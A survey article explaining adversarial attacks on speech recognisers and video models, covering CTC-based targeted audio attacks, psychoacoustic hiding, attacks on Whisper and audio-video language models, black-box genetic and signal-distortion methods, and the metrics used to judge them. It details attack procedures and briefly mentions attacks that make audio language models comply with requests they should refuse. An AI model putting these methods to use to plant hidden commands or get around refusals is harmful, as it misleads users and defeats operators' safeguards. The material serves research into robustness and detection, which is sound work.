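# Adversarial examples against speech and video recognition, and how they are detected

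## What is an adversarial recording or video, and how is an attack measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, while a person perceives the input much as before. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. Researchers first studied the problem on photographs, then found it in speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text, and in video models, which label or describe a clip.

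Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe an early audio attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, against Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Their demonstration page of the same name has two recordings that sound almost alike. DeepSpeech transcribes the original as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the altered one as "okay google browse to evil dot com". They concede that a careful listener can hear a difference, but it is subtle.

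In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) altered clips from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos in 101 action classes. The network classified an altered BabyCrawling clip as PlayingBasketball, though its frames look the same as the originals. The perturbation falls almost to zero over the last 20 frames, but the network still got every one of them wrong.

### From sound to text

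A digital recording is a long list of numbers. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 of them per second, each a signed 16-bit value, and reduces them to a smaller set before its neural network processes them. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. Filters remove noise and high frequencies, since most human speech lies between 300 and 3,000 Hz. The recogniser then cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, 50 per second in DeepSpeech. For each frame, a Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is, a Mel filter weights the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, and a logarithm imitates the ear's response to loudness. A final transform produces a short list of coefficients, which are the frame's spectral features.

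A recurrent network processes the features one frame at a time, carrying a state from each frame to the next. At every frame, it outputs a probability for each letter, the space, and a special "blank" symbol.

Training a speech recognizer is awkward because nobody has marked where in the recording each letter falls. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced a method, known as CTC, that gets around this by considering every possible placement. Each placement, or alignment, assigns one symbol to each frame, and that symbol may be a blank. Merging repeated symbols and then dropping the blanks turns an alignment into text. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) illustrates this with the word "cat" over six frames. With the blank written as a dash, both "c c a – t t" and "– c a a a t" reduce to "cat", and by Hannun's formula so do 82 other alignments. The blank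 also keeps double letters apart, since "hello" would collapse to "helo" without one between the two l's.

The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame. The probability of a text is the sum over all its alignments, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

P(text) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

CTC loss = −log P(text)

Here π runs over the alignments of the text, and y_i(π_i) is the probability at frame i of the symbol that π puts there. The loss measures how improbable a text is, given the recording. For example, if a recording has two frames, each with probability 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank, three alignments reduce to "a" (a a, a –, – a), with probabilities 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24. The text "a" therefore has probability 0.64 and, with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.45. The empty text has a single alignment, with probability 0.36 and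 a loss of 1.02. Real recordings have too many alignments to list (100 frames and 50 letters already allow roughly 10^40), but an algorithm that merges partial alignments computes the sum quickly.

A decoder then picks the text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol at each frame. In the small example, it picks two blanks and produces an empty transcript, although "a" is the more probable text. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of each one's alignments. The choice of decoder can affect whether an attack works, and Carlini and Wagner's quietest examples were reliable only against greedy decoding.

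Engineers train the network by adjusting its parameters until the correct text has a low loss. The Carlini and Wagner attack keeps the parameters fixed and instead adjusts the recording until some other text has a low loss.

Newer recognisers often don't output a letter for each frame. Whisper, an openly released OpenAI model, splits audio into 30-second chunks. Each chunk becomes 3,000 frames with 80 frequency bands, or 128 in later versions, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which describes a system built on Whisper. An encoder turns the chunk into features, and a decoder generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time until it outputs an end token, as *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes. The attacker's loss for such a model is the improbability of a sequence of tokens, with no sum over alignments. An attacker can also target the end token, because if the model outputs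 it early, the rest of the speech isn't transcribed.

### Video models

Video models differ mainly in the stage at which they combine frames. The networks that Wei and colleagues attacked combine them late. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, first extracts features from each frame separately. A recurrent network then processes these features in order, linking the frames only through the state it carries from one to the next.

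A 3D convolutional network combines information from several frames starting in its first layer. Its filters span height, width and a few successive frames, so they respond to movement as well as shape. C3D and I3D, two action classifiers that appear often in the attack literature, are both 3D convolutional networks. I3D adapts an image network by extending its 2D filters along the time axis. Some models combine 3D convolution with recurrent layers. *LipNet* (2016), a lip-reading model, has three 3D convolutional layers followed by two recurrent layers, and is trained with the same CTC loss as DeepSpeech.

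Transformers cut a clip into patches and compute how much weight to give every other patch when processing each one, so a patch from the last second can draw directly on one from the first. Video language models join a video encoder, now usually a transformer, to a language model. The encoder extracts video features, a template places them next to the user's question, and the language model generates an answer (*FMM-Attack*, 2024). Before the encoder runs, the system discards most of the clip. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the whole process as A = T(φ(V), Q), where V is the video, Q the question, A the answer, T the model, and φ the rule that selects a small number of frames. Some models sample frames evenly, while others use scene changes or a learned measure of importance. If an attacker alters only three frames, φ may drop all three.

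### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient shows in which direction a small change to each audio sample or pixel moves the output. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can use only the model's outputs or only a different model.

Where outputs are available, the cost of an attack is the number of queries, that is, of inputs the attacker sends to the model to see what comes back. Abdullah and colleagues put earlier black-box attacks on audio at hundreds of thousands of queries for one recording, and their own at fewer than 15. *VideoSTF* (2026) allows at most 30 for its attack on video language models, which makes them repeat themselves by reordering or otherwise changing the clip in time. (A viewer would notice some of these changes, such as playing a clip backwards,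 so not everything in this literature is an adversarial example in the strict sense.)

An attacker who cannot query the target model has to rely on transfer, the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was made on. Zhang and colleagues trained their attack on a small open model, InternVL-2.5-1B, and tested it on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, commercial models of that time. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) starts from the premise that perturbations added directly to a waveform often transfer poorly to recognisers the attacker cannot inspect.

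Goals differ as well. A targeted attack aims at one chosen output, an untargeted attack at any wrong one. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, express the difference through the loss L. With x the original input, y the model's output on it, t the target and δ the perturbation, the attacker looks for the δ that does one of the following:

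- targeted: minimise L(f(x + δ), t)
- untargeted: maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

In both cases the size of δ must stay below some limit ε. The usefulness of an untargeted attack on speech depends on who the adversary is. Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks mostly uninteresting, because getting "test sentense" written for "test sentence" does little for an adversary. Abdullah and colleagues considered a dissident whose calls a government transcribes and searches for keywords. Almost any garbling would be enough for that person.

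An attacker may also know about the defence and design the attack to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner's minimal examples stopped working when a little random noise was added, too little to upset the transcription of ordinary speech. When Carlini and Wagner included noise in the optimisation, they obtained recordings that survived it, so a defender who had relied on added noise would have been vulnerable to an adaptive attack. These recordings needed a perturbation about 10 decibels louder than the minimal one, or roughly three times the amplitude, and surviving MP3 compression needed one about 15 decibels louder. A defence's success against attackers who ignore it is therefore best read as an upper limit on its success against adaptive attacks.

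### How large is the change?

For video, most papers borrow their measures from work on images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Zhang and colleagues set its limit at 16/255, so no value moves by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. A limit on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, allows a large change in one spot if the rest barely changes. Wei and colleagues report the mean absolute perturbation, which is the average change per pixel and doesn't show how the changes are distributed. A change of one step throughout a 40-frame clip has the same mean as a change of 40 steps throughout a single frame with the other 39 untouched, but the two may look different.

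For audio, Carlini and Wagner compare loudness at the peak:

dB(x) = max_i 20·log10(x_i)

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

Here x_i is the absolute value of the i-th sample. The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and a lower number means a quieter perturbation. At −36 dB, the ratio of the two peaks is 10^(−36/20) = 10^(−1.8) ≈ 0.016, so the perturbation's peak is about 1.6% of the recording's peak. If the loudest sample in the recording is 20,000, the perturbation never exceeds about 317. At −20 dB, the ratio is 10%.

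This measure does not depend on when the peaks occur. A hiss at −36 dB may be inaudible under a loud vowel but obvious in the pause after it, and the formula gives the same number in both cases. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that it may be an imperfect measure of distortion. Norms and decibel figures are proxies for perception, which can be tested directly by asking listeners. Abdullah and colleagues did this with paid listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found no statistically significant difference in how the listeners perceived ordinary and perturbed audio.

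### Did the attack work, and did anyone catch it?

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. In the DeepSpeech case, the speaker's sentence and the false transcript each have seven words and share none, so there are seven substitutions and the word error rate is 100%. The same transcript has a rate of zero when measured against the sentence the attacker wanted. Insertions can raise the rate above 100%. The measure also counts all words equally, so "test sentense" scores 50%, though any reader would understand it, while a ten-word instruction that loses its "not" scores 10%.

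The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. (Papers often shorten it to ASR, which is also the usual abbreviation for automatic speech recognition.) The criterion for success varies. Carlini and Wagner counted a recording only if its transcript matched the target exactly. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, any wrong label counts, and Wei and colleagues call the resulting percentage the fooling ratio. The rate also depends on which inputs are included. *VideoSTF* counts only clips on which the model behaved normally before the attack. Without such a rule, mistakes the model would have made anyway could count as successes.

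Attacks are harder to measure when a model answers in free text, because an answer can be partly wrong, or correct but worded differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how far a model's score fell on MMBench-Video, a set of questions about clips lasting 30 seconds to 6 minutes, instead of counting flipped answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. They report an average improvement of 22.8% over the best earlier attacks, which is not the share of clips that fooled the model.

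A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that set off the alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a single pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three adversarial clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial clip has the higher score in seven of the nine possible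 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. With the threshold at 0.5, the true positive rate is two thirds and the false positive rate is one third. AUC alone does not show how many false alarms an operator would face in a day.

### What time adds

In a recording or a clip, unlike a still image, a change at one moment can affect the output at a later one. In the crawling-baby clip, the recurrent network's state carried the effect of the early frames into the nearly untouched ones at the end. But the effect fades. In another example, Wei and colleagues allowed changes only to the first eight frames, and the last four frames of the clip regained their correct labels. An attacker can also choose where in the recording or clip to put the change, and concentrating it in a few frames leaves fewer places to find it.

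Length makes things harder for the attacker too. Zhang and colleagues considered it impractical to optimise a perturbation step by step for videos that may run to thousands of frames, so they trained a separate network to produce perturbations. Video language models add another obstacle by selecting and pooling frames. *VidDoS* (2026), an attack meant to keep such models from giving short answers, treats these steps as a kind of filter that dilutes faint noise spread over all the pixels before it reaches the part of the model that generates text.

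The defender mainly gains redundancy. Successive frames of a clip usually show nearly the same scene, so a model's outputs on them should agree after accounting for motion. This agreement is called temporal consistency. Optical flow estimates the motion as the distance each pixel travels from one frame to the next. Speech has a similar property, called temporal dependency. The first half of a recording, transcribed alone, should give about the same words as the first half of the full transcript. A perturbation optimised for the whole recording may well fail on the half. Both checks work without knowledge of the perturbation, and a single photograph allows no comparable check.

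Attackers can use the same regularities. Zhang and colleagues trained their perturbation network on batches of frames from the same video so that its output would be coherent over time. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on models for autonomous driving that first perturbs the objects in each frame and then the regions that move between one frame and the next. These smoother perturbations would probably be harder to detect by comparing neighbouring frames, but measuring how much harder would require testing them against a detector.

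## How can altered speech make a recogniser write a chosen sentence?

With white-box access, an attacker can use the recogniser's gradients to search for a small change to the audio that makes a chosen sentence the most probable transcript. The first attempts on neural recognisers could cause errors in the transcript but could not make the recogniser write a chosen sentence.

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a network similar to DeepSpeech 2, trained with the CTC loss. They wanted to raise the word error rate, but it changes in jumps as whole words flip, so it has no useful gradient. They instead used a loss that multiplies the error rate by a smooth quantity, which grows as the model's score for a wrong text rises relative to its score for the right one. In untargeted attacks on 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, this loss produced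 2.3 times the word error rate that attacking the CTC loss did, at the smallest perturbation limit they tried. About 100 listeners told altered clips from originals 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Targeted attacks were less successful. In one example, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", and the network wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded unlike the original speech, the transcript was wrong but did not resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on the vision systems they also attacked.

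### Writing any sentence

Carlini and Wagner removed the restriction to similar-sounding phrases the following year. They start from the problem an attacker would like to solve, which is to find the quietest δ that yields exactly the target t:

minimise dB_x(δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t

Here C is the transcript after decoding. Gradient descent cannot work with this constraint, because the transcript switches from one text to another with nothing in between. They therefore replace it with the CTC loss of the target, which changes gradually. Minimising the peak of δ directly causes trouble too, since the optimiser tends to oscillate around a solution. They minimise the sum of squared changes instead and keep the peak below a limit τ:

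minimise ‖δ‖² + c·CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c sets how much weight the target gets against quietness. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Feed x + δ to the recogniser and compute the CTC loss of the target.
2. Pass the gradient back through the network and the feature extraction to the raw samples.
3. Adjust all the samples at once.
4. When the transcript matches the target, lower τ and carry on from the current δ, until no solution turns up.

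Earlier researchers had found the second step difficult. Each stage of the feature extraction has a derivative, so the chain rule gives the effect of every audio sample on the loss, and the attacker never has to turn altered features back into sound. The third step also differs from earlier work on "hidden voice commands", which built sounds one frame at a time.

Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence takes many small steps. On images, one step in the direction of the gradient's sign is often enough. On DeepSpeech, a single step could cause a wrong transcript but not a chosen one, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linearity of the feature extraction and the recurrent layers.

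The attack was tested on the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences as targets for each clip. DeepSpeech wrote the target exactly in every case. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the recording's peak, which the paper compares to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. But the 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation reaches 18% of the peak. Each extra character in the target raised the perturbation by about 0.1 dB. One example took roughly an hour to generate on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten ran in parallel.

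A second version of the attack is quieter. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX", the CTC loss still rewards making the A more A-like, which adds noise for no benefit. Carlini and Wagner therefore fix one alignment π, taken from a first successful attack, and give each frame i its own loss:

ℓ_i = max( max_{s≠π_i} y_i(s) − y_i(π_i), 0 )

This is zero once the wanted symbol π_i scores higher than every other symbol s. The paper puts the two terms in the opposite order, evidently by mistake, since that would reward the wrong symbols. Each character gets its own weight, so that a difficult letter doesn't force extra noise onto the easy ones. The mean perturbation fell to −38 dB, but the attack then produced the exact sentence only under greedy decoding.

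The same method works on sound that contains no speech. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as chosen sentences, with added noise at a mean of −20 dB, after 20,000 steps rather than the 5,000 allowed for speech. They could also encode 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, with noise at −18 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took noise below −45 dB, so erasing speech is much easier than writing it. This partly explains why they found long recordings easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the chosen sentence and keep the ones that do.

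The 100% figure applies only to a digital file that reaches the model unchanged. The examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone, and Carlini and Wagner left open whether they would fool any other recogniser.

Miao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FAAG*, later made the attack faster by altering only the start of a clip. They divide the number of frames by the number of characters in the original transcript and use the result to estimate how much audio the target needs. If a ten-second clip has 500 frames and a 100-character transcript, a 20-character target plus a space needs about 105 frames, or 2.1 seconds. Against DeepSpeech, this cut generation time by around 60%, with an average success rate above 85%. They count an attack as successful if the target appears anywhere in the transcript, which is looser than requiring an exact match because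 the rest of the speaker's sentence may follow the target.

### Hiding the noise under the speech

The limit τ depends on the loudest moment of the recording but applies throughout, so the noise can stand out in the pauses. If the recording peaks at 20,000, a limit of −31 dB lets the perturbation reach about 560 everywhere, even in a pause where the background stays within 50. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that attacks with this kind of limit add a little noise consistently throughout the clip.

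A better limit can be based on human hearing. A loud sound makes quieter sounds inaudible at nearby frequencies (frequency masking) and shortly before and after it (temporal masking). MP3 compression discards sounds that masking hides, and an attacker can put noise in the same places. *Disappeared Command* (2022) describes earlier attacks of this type as using both effects. Qin and colleagues calculate only frequency masking, but they repeat the calculation for short overlapping windows, so the limit still follows changes in the speech's loudness.

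Each window has 2,048 samples and lasts 128 milliseconds. They measure the strength of every frequency in the window on a decibel scale that sets the strongest at 96. A frequency counts as a masker if it is a local peak, would be audible in silence, and is the strongest within half a Bark. (The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's frequency resolution.) Each masker raises the hearing threshold most at its own frequency and less at frequencies further away.

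For example, by the formulas in their appendix, a single 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold at that frequency from about 3 dB to about 52 dB. The threshold is about 32 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, and about 25 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. Masking reaches further towards high frequencies than low ones, and the asymmetry grows with loudness. Adding the contributions of all maskers to the threshold in silence gives a single threshold θ_x(k) for each frequency k.

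The threshold enters the attacker's loss as a penalty:

ℓ = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), t) + α·ℓ_θ(x, δ)

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = average over k of max( p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0 )

The first term measures how improbable the target is, and p_δ(k) is the strength of the perturbation at frequency k. Anything below the threshold adds no penalty. A 40 dB component at 1,000 Hz adds none under the tone in the example, but the same component adds 37 in a silent pause, where the threshold is 3 dB. The optimiser therefore moves the perturbation out of the pauses and into the loud speech, where it may become stronger than the old limit allowed.

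Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold while it also has to hold the target sentence in place. Qin and colleagues split the work into two stages:

- In the first, α is zero and no sample may change by more than 2,000, on a scale that runs to 32,768. Every ten steps, if the recogniser writes the target, they tighten the limit by a fifth or more. This lasts 1,000 steps and closely resembles the Carlini and Wagner attack.
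- In the second, they drop that limit and set α to 0.05. Every 20 steps, if the transcript still matches the target, they raise α by a fifth. Every 50 steps, if it doesn't, they lower α by a fifth. This lasts 4,000 steps.

They attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser with an encoder and a decoder, like Whisper. For 1,000 LibriSpeech clips, each with a target sentence of about the original's length, Lingvo wrote the target exactly every time. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without an error, and so reproduced the attackers' sentences more reliably than the speakers' own. (Echo from simulated rooms was enough to undo all of these examples.)

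### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed control questions. Each person wore headphones, could replay the clips, and did 20 comparisons in one of three experiments. The earlier attack in the table is Carlini and Wagner's, run on the same clips with the same targets.

| Question | Reference value | Earlier attack | Attack with masking |
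|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: does it contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% for unaltered speech | 66% | 23% |
| Original and altered clip: which is more natural? (chose the original) | 50% for guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Original and altered clip: are they identical? (answered yes) | 85% for the same clip twice | 24% | 76% |

Masking clearly helps. In a real attack, a listener would most likely hear the clip without the original for comparison, and would have little reason to suspect it. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, although with roughly 26 people in each experiment, a small real difference could have gone unnoticed. When listeners heard the clip side by side with the original, they still preferred the original two times out of three, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is accurate only for clips heard alone.

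Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had already taken hearing thresholds from the MP3 standard. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser of an older design in which a neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate search through a graph of possible words finds the most likely sentence. Partial reverse engineering of an Amazon Echo suggested to them that it used Kaldi, but they fed their files directly into Kaldi and did not attack the Echo.

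Schönherr and colleagues also choose where in the recording each sound of the target should go. They use an algorithm called forced alignment to match the target's speech sounds to the best-fitting frames of the original, and the gradient steps start from that alignment. Carlini and Wagner instead use the CTC loss to find an alignment during the attack. Schönherr's team reports targeted success in up to 98% of cases with their best settings, and less than two minutes of computation on an ordinary processor for a ten-second file.

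In their listening test, people transcribed the altered recordings and wrote down the original words, never the hidden ones. This shows that people can't make out the hidden command, but a recording with plainly audible noise can also pass such a test. In a separate part of the study, listeners rated sound quality, and using the hearing thresholds improved the ratings considerably. Qin and colleagues don't compare the two attacks directly because they consider the recognisers too different.

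### Whisper

These versions of DeepSpeech, Lingvo and Kaldi date from the late 2010s. Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on far more speech and handles ordinary noise and unfamiliar recordings well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether it also handles adversarial noise. They attacked every size then available, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, with full access to each model.

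They measure the perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log10(‖x‖/‖δ‖), which compares the whole recording, x, with the whole perturbation, δ, rather than their peaks. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation, and at 40 dB the perturbation's overall amplitude is 1% of the recording's.

The untargeted attack raised the loss of the correct transcript over 200 gradient steps on each of 75 LibriSpeech clips, shrinking δ back to the limit whenever it grew too large. The targeted attack took up to 2,000 steps, about 25 minutes per clip on the medium model, and was run on only 17 clips. Its target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Carlini and Wagner's method worked poorly at first because the first token of the target was especially hard to force. Whisper generates each token from the ones before it, so a wrong start can spoil the rest. Giving the first token twice the weight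 of each other token in the loss solved most of the problem.

| Whisper model | Word error rate, unaltered | Word error rate, untargeted attack at 40 dB | Exact target reached | Mean ratio in targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny, English only | 3.4% | 87.8% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB |
| base, English only | 3.0% | 81.7% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| small, English only | 1.9% | 53.9% | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
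| medium, English only | 1.7% | 39.3% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| tiny | 5.8% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

Larger models resisted the untargeted attack better, but the large model's word error rate still reached 34%, which would ruin most transcripts. White noise as strong as the speech raised that model's error rate to 32.6%, so the adversarial perturbation did slightly more damage with a hundredth of the amplitude. A conventional recogniser with 165 million parameters, trained only on LibriSpeech, did about as badly as the small Whisper models, so Whisper's enormous training set apparently gave no protection.

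The targeted results are less certain. Across the four model sizes available in both versions, the attack reached its target in 60 of 68 attempts on English-only models and 47 of 68 on multilingual ones. This fits Olivier and Raj's suggestion that multilingual training helps a little, but 17 clips are too few to rank individual models. The paper is also inconsistent about the two largest models. According to its text, an attack succeeds only above 30 dB, but the averages for medium and large are below that, so some of the attacks counted as successes must have been louder than the rule allows.

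Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection. Unless the user specifies a language, the model detects one first and then transcribes accordingly. Olivier and Raj made the medium model detect the wrong language with only 30 gradient steps, at 45 dB. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in its training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and false languages. Italian transcripts were less affected. The attack targets only the language label, so the attacker doesn't choose the words that Whisper writes.

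### Models of 2025 and 2026

Speech now often goes straight into a language model that answers questions about it or acts on it, and attackers have begun to target these systems too. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) mentions two targeted attacks from 2025. Chang Liu and colleagues used either faint perturbations or specially made music to make speech translation systems produce malicious translations. AdvWave, by Mintong Kang and colleagues, made audio language models comply with requests they should refuse.

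Hussain and colleagues studied untargeted attacks on models that take sound, video and text together, changing only the sound. They mainly attacked VideoLLAMA2, a model from 2024, and their main test was AVQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about clips that often require both seeing and hearing. Starting from a recording of bells, they optimised a single ten-second perturbation to work on all the clips, repeated as often as necessary.

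One study compared six loss functions for attacking a model. One lowers the probability of the right answer, another pushes the audio encoder's output away from its normal value, and the rest interfere with the model's attention or internal states. The encoder loss alone reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 11%. With all six combined, accuracy fell to 3.9%, and the model was nearly as confident in its wrong answers as it had been in its answers on unaltered clips.

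The perturbation behind the 3.9% was far larger than those in the Whisper tests. Its signal-to-noise ratio, measured in a way that ignores overall volume, was −6.23 dB, so it had about four times as much energy as the original sound. In the untargeted Whisper attack at 40 dB, the perturbation had a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy. The paper lists limits between 0.3 and 1.0, on a scale where 1.0 is the loudest possible sample, but doesn't state which one applied to this run. Hussain and colleagues describe some of their attacks as having low perceptual distortion, but they rely on an image-similarity measure applied to spectrograms and didn't test the attacks on listeners. A person could hardly miss a perturbation stronger than the original sound, so this isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense.

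Loudness alone doesn't explain the drop, however. The loss that lowers the probability of the right answer produced an even louder perturbation, at −11.48 dB, but under the same training schedule it changed only 10.27% of the correct answers. A model without usable audio could also still use the video and guess among the options, so it should score above 3.9%.

The perturbations made for VideoLLAMA2 also raised Whisper Large-v2's word error rate, but louder ones did not always raise it more. The encoder attack, at −1.77 dB, raised it by 96 percentage points, and the louder combined attack by 49. An attack on visual attention, with nearly the same distortion as the encoder attack, raised it by only 10. These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion.

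The newer models in the study resisted the attacks much better, even though the attacker had full access to their gradients. Using the loss that lowers the probability of the right answer, Hussain and colleagues changed 5.1% of correct answers on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.4% on Qwen 3 Omni, both released in 2025. The encoder loss cut the similarity between normal and attacked features to only 0.74 and 0.93 on these two models, compared with 0.50 on VideoLLAMA2 (1 would mean no change in direction). The team did not run the combined attack on either Qwen model. The low figures may also partly reflect short optimisation, since the first loss went from changing 10% of correct answers on VideoLLAMA2 to 93% when the team optimised for longer on more clips.

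## How can a speech recogniser be fooled without access to its insides?

An attacker without access to a recogniser's gradients can try changes and watch the output, distort the sound in a way that should disrupt any recogniser, or run a white-box attack on another model and rely on the result also fooling the target. The number of queries to the target ranges from hundreds of thousands to none.

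### Trial and error

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many random guesses and needs only the probability that the network assigns to each command. They chose it because they believed that gradients couldn't pass through the feature extraction, but Carlini and Wagner disproved this the same year.

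The search starts with many copies of the clip, each with random noise on some of its samples, and then repeats three steps:

1. Selection: query the network with every copy. The higher the probability of the target word, the likelier a copy is to become a parent.
2. Crossover: build each child from a mixture of two parents' samples. If three successive samples are 102, −40 and 15 in one parent and 99, −38 and 20 in the other, the child might get 102, −38 and 20. Both parents are near-copies of the same clip, so the child still sounds like it, and it may combine useful noise from both.
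3. Mutation: occasionally add fresh noise to a child's samples, so that the search can find changes that neither parent has.

Alzantot and colleagues confined the noise to the lower 8 of each sample's 16 bits, which keeps it below 0.8% of the largest possible value. They tried to turn each of 500 clips into each of nine other words and succeeded in 87% of cases within 500 rounds, with a median time of 37 seconds. In 1,500 judgements, 23 listeners named the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. Without a figure for unaltered clips, it is unclear how many of the errors in that last group the noise caused.

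Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, applied the method to DeepSpeech, which can write any text. They scored each copy by the CTC loss of the target, calculated from DeepSpeech's letter probabilities, and put the noise above 7,000 Hz, where hearing is less sensitive. They also let the mutation probability p change during the search:

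p_new = α·p_old + β / |current best score − previous best score|

Here α and β are constants. When the best score hardly improves, the second term grows and the search adds more noise, which can move it out of a local optimum.

Random noise becomes less useful as the transcript nears the target, because most changes spoil letters that are already right. Once the transcript was within two character edits of the target, Taori and colleagues switched to estimating the gradient. They changed one audio sample slightly, queried the model again, and divided the change in loss by the change in the sample. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so a full gradient would take 80,000 queries. They therefore tested only 100 randomly chosen samples per round.

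The paper tested the attack on 100 clips, each with a random two-word target. After at most 3,000 rounds, DeepSpeech transcribed 35% of the clips exactly as their targets. The average transcript was 2.3 character edits from the target, which the paper reports as 89.25% text similarity. This overstates the similarity, because it divides the edits by the length of the original text rather than the shorter target. For an 11-letter target, 2.3 edits would mean 79% similarity.

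The altered audio had a correlation of 94.6% with the original, compared with 99.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, it carries about 12% as much energy as the speech at the lower correlation. Taori and colleagues didn't test whether listeners noticed the noise.

Attacks on full sentences need so many queries because each query returns only one score for the whole recording. With a one-word classifier, any noise that favours the target raises that score, and the target competes with few other labels. In a transcript, the noise must produce the right letters in the right order across many frames, and one score doesn't show which samples to change. Two later overviews of the field, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) and *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition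 Systems* (2024), put the Taori attack at about 300,000 queries, compared with about 1,000 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which gets a full gradient at every step.

Both genetic attacks also need probabilities, so neither would work as designed on a product that returns only text.

### Distorting the signal

An attacker who only wants a wrong transcript needs far fewer queries. Abdullah and colleagues based their attack on the idea that recognisers depend on faint parts of the speech signal that people can do without. The attack is known as Kenansville because a recogniser transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

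The attack first splits a recording into components. One version uses the Fourier transform, which yields pure tones. Another uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording itself. The attacker deletes every component weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. If the recogniser still transcribes the result correctly, the attacker raises the threshold. Otherwise, the attacker lowers it to recover some sound quality. Each query halves the range of thresholds left to try, so 15 queries can choose among 32,768 settings.

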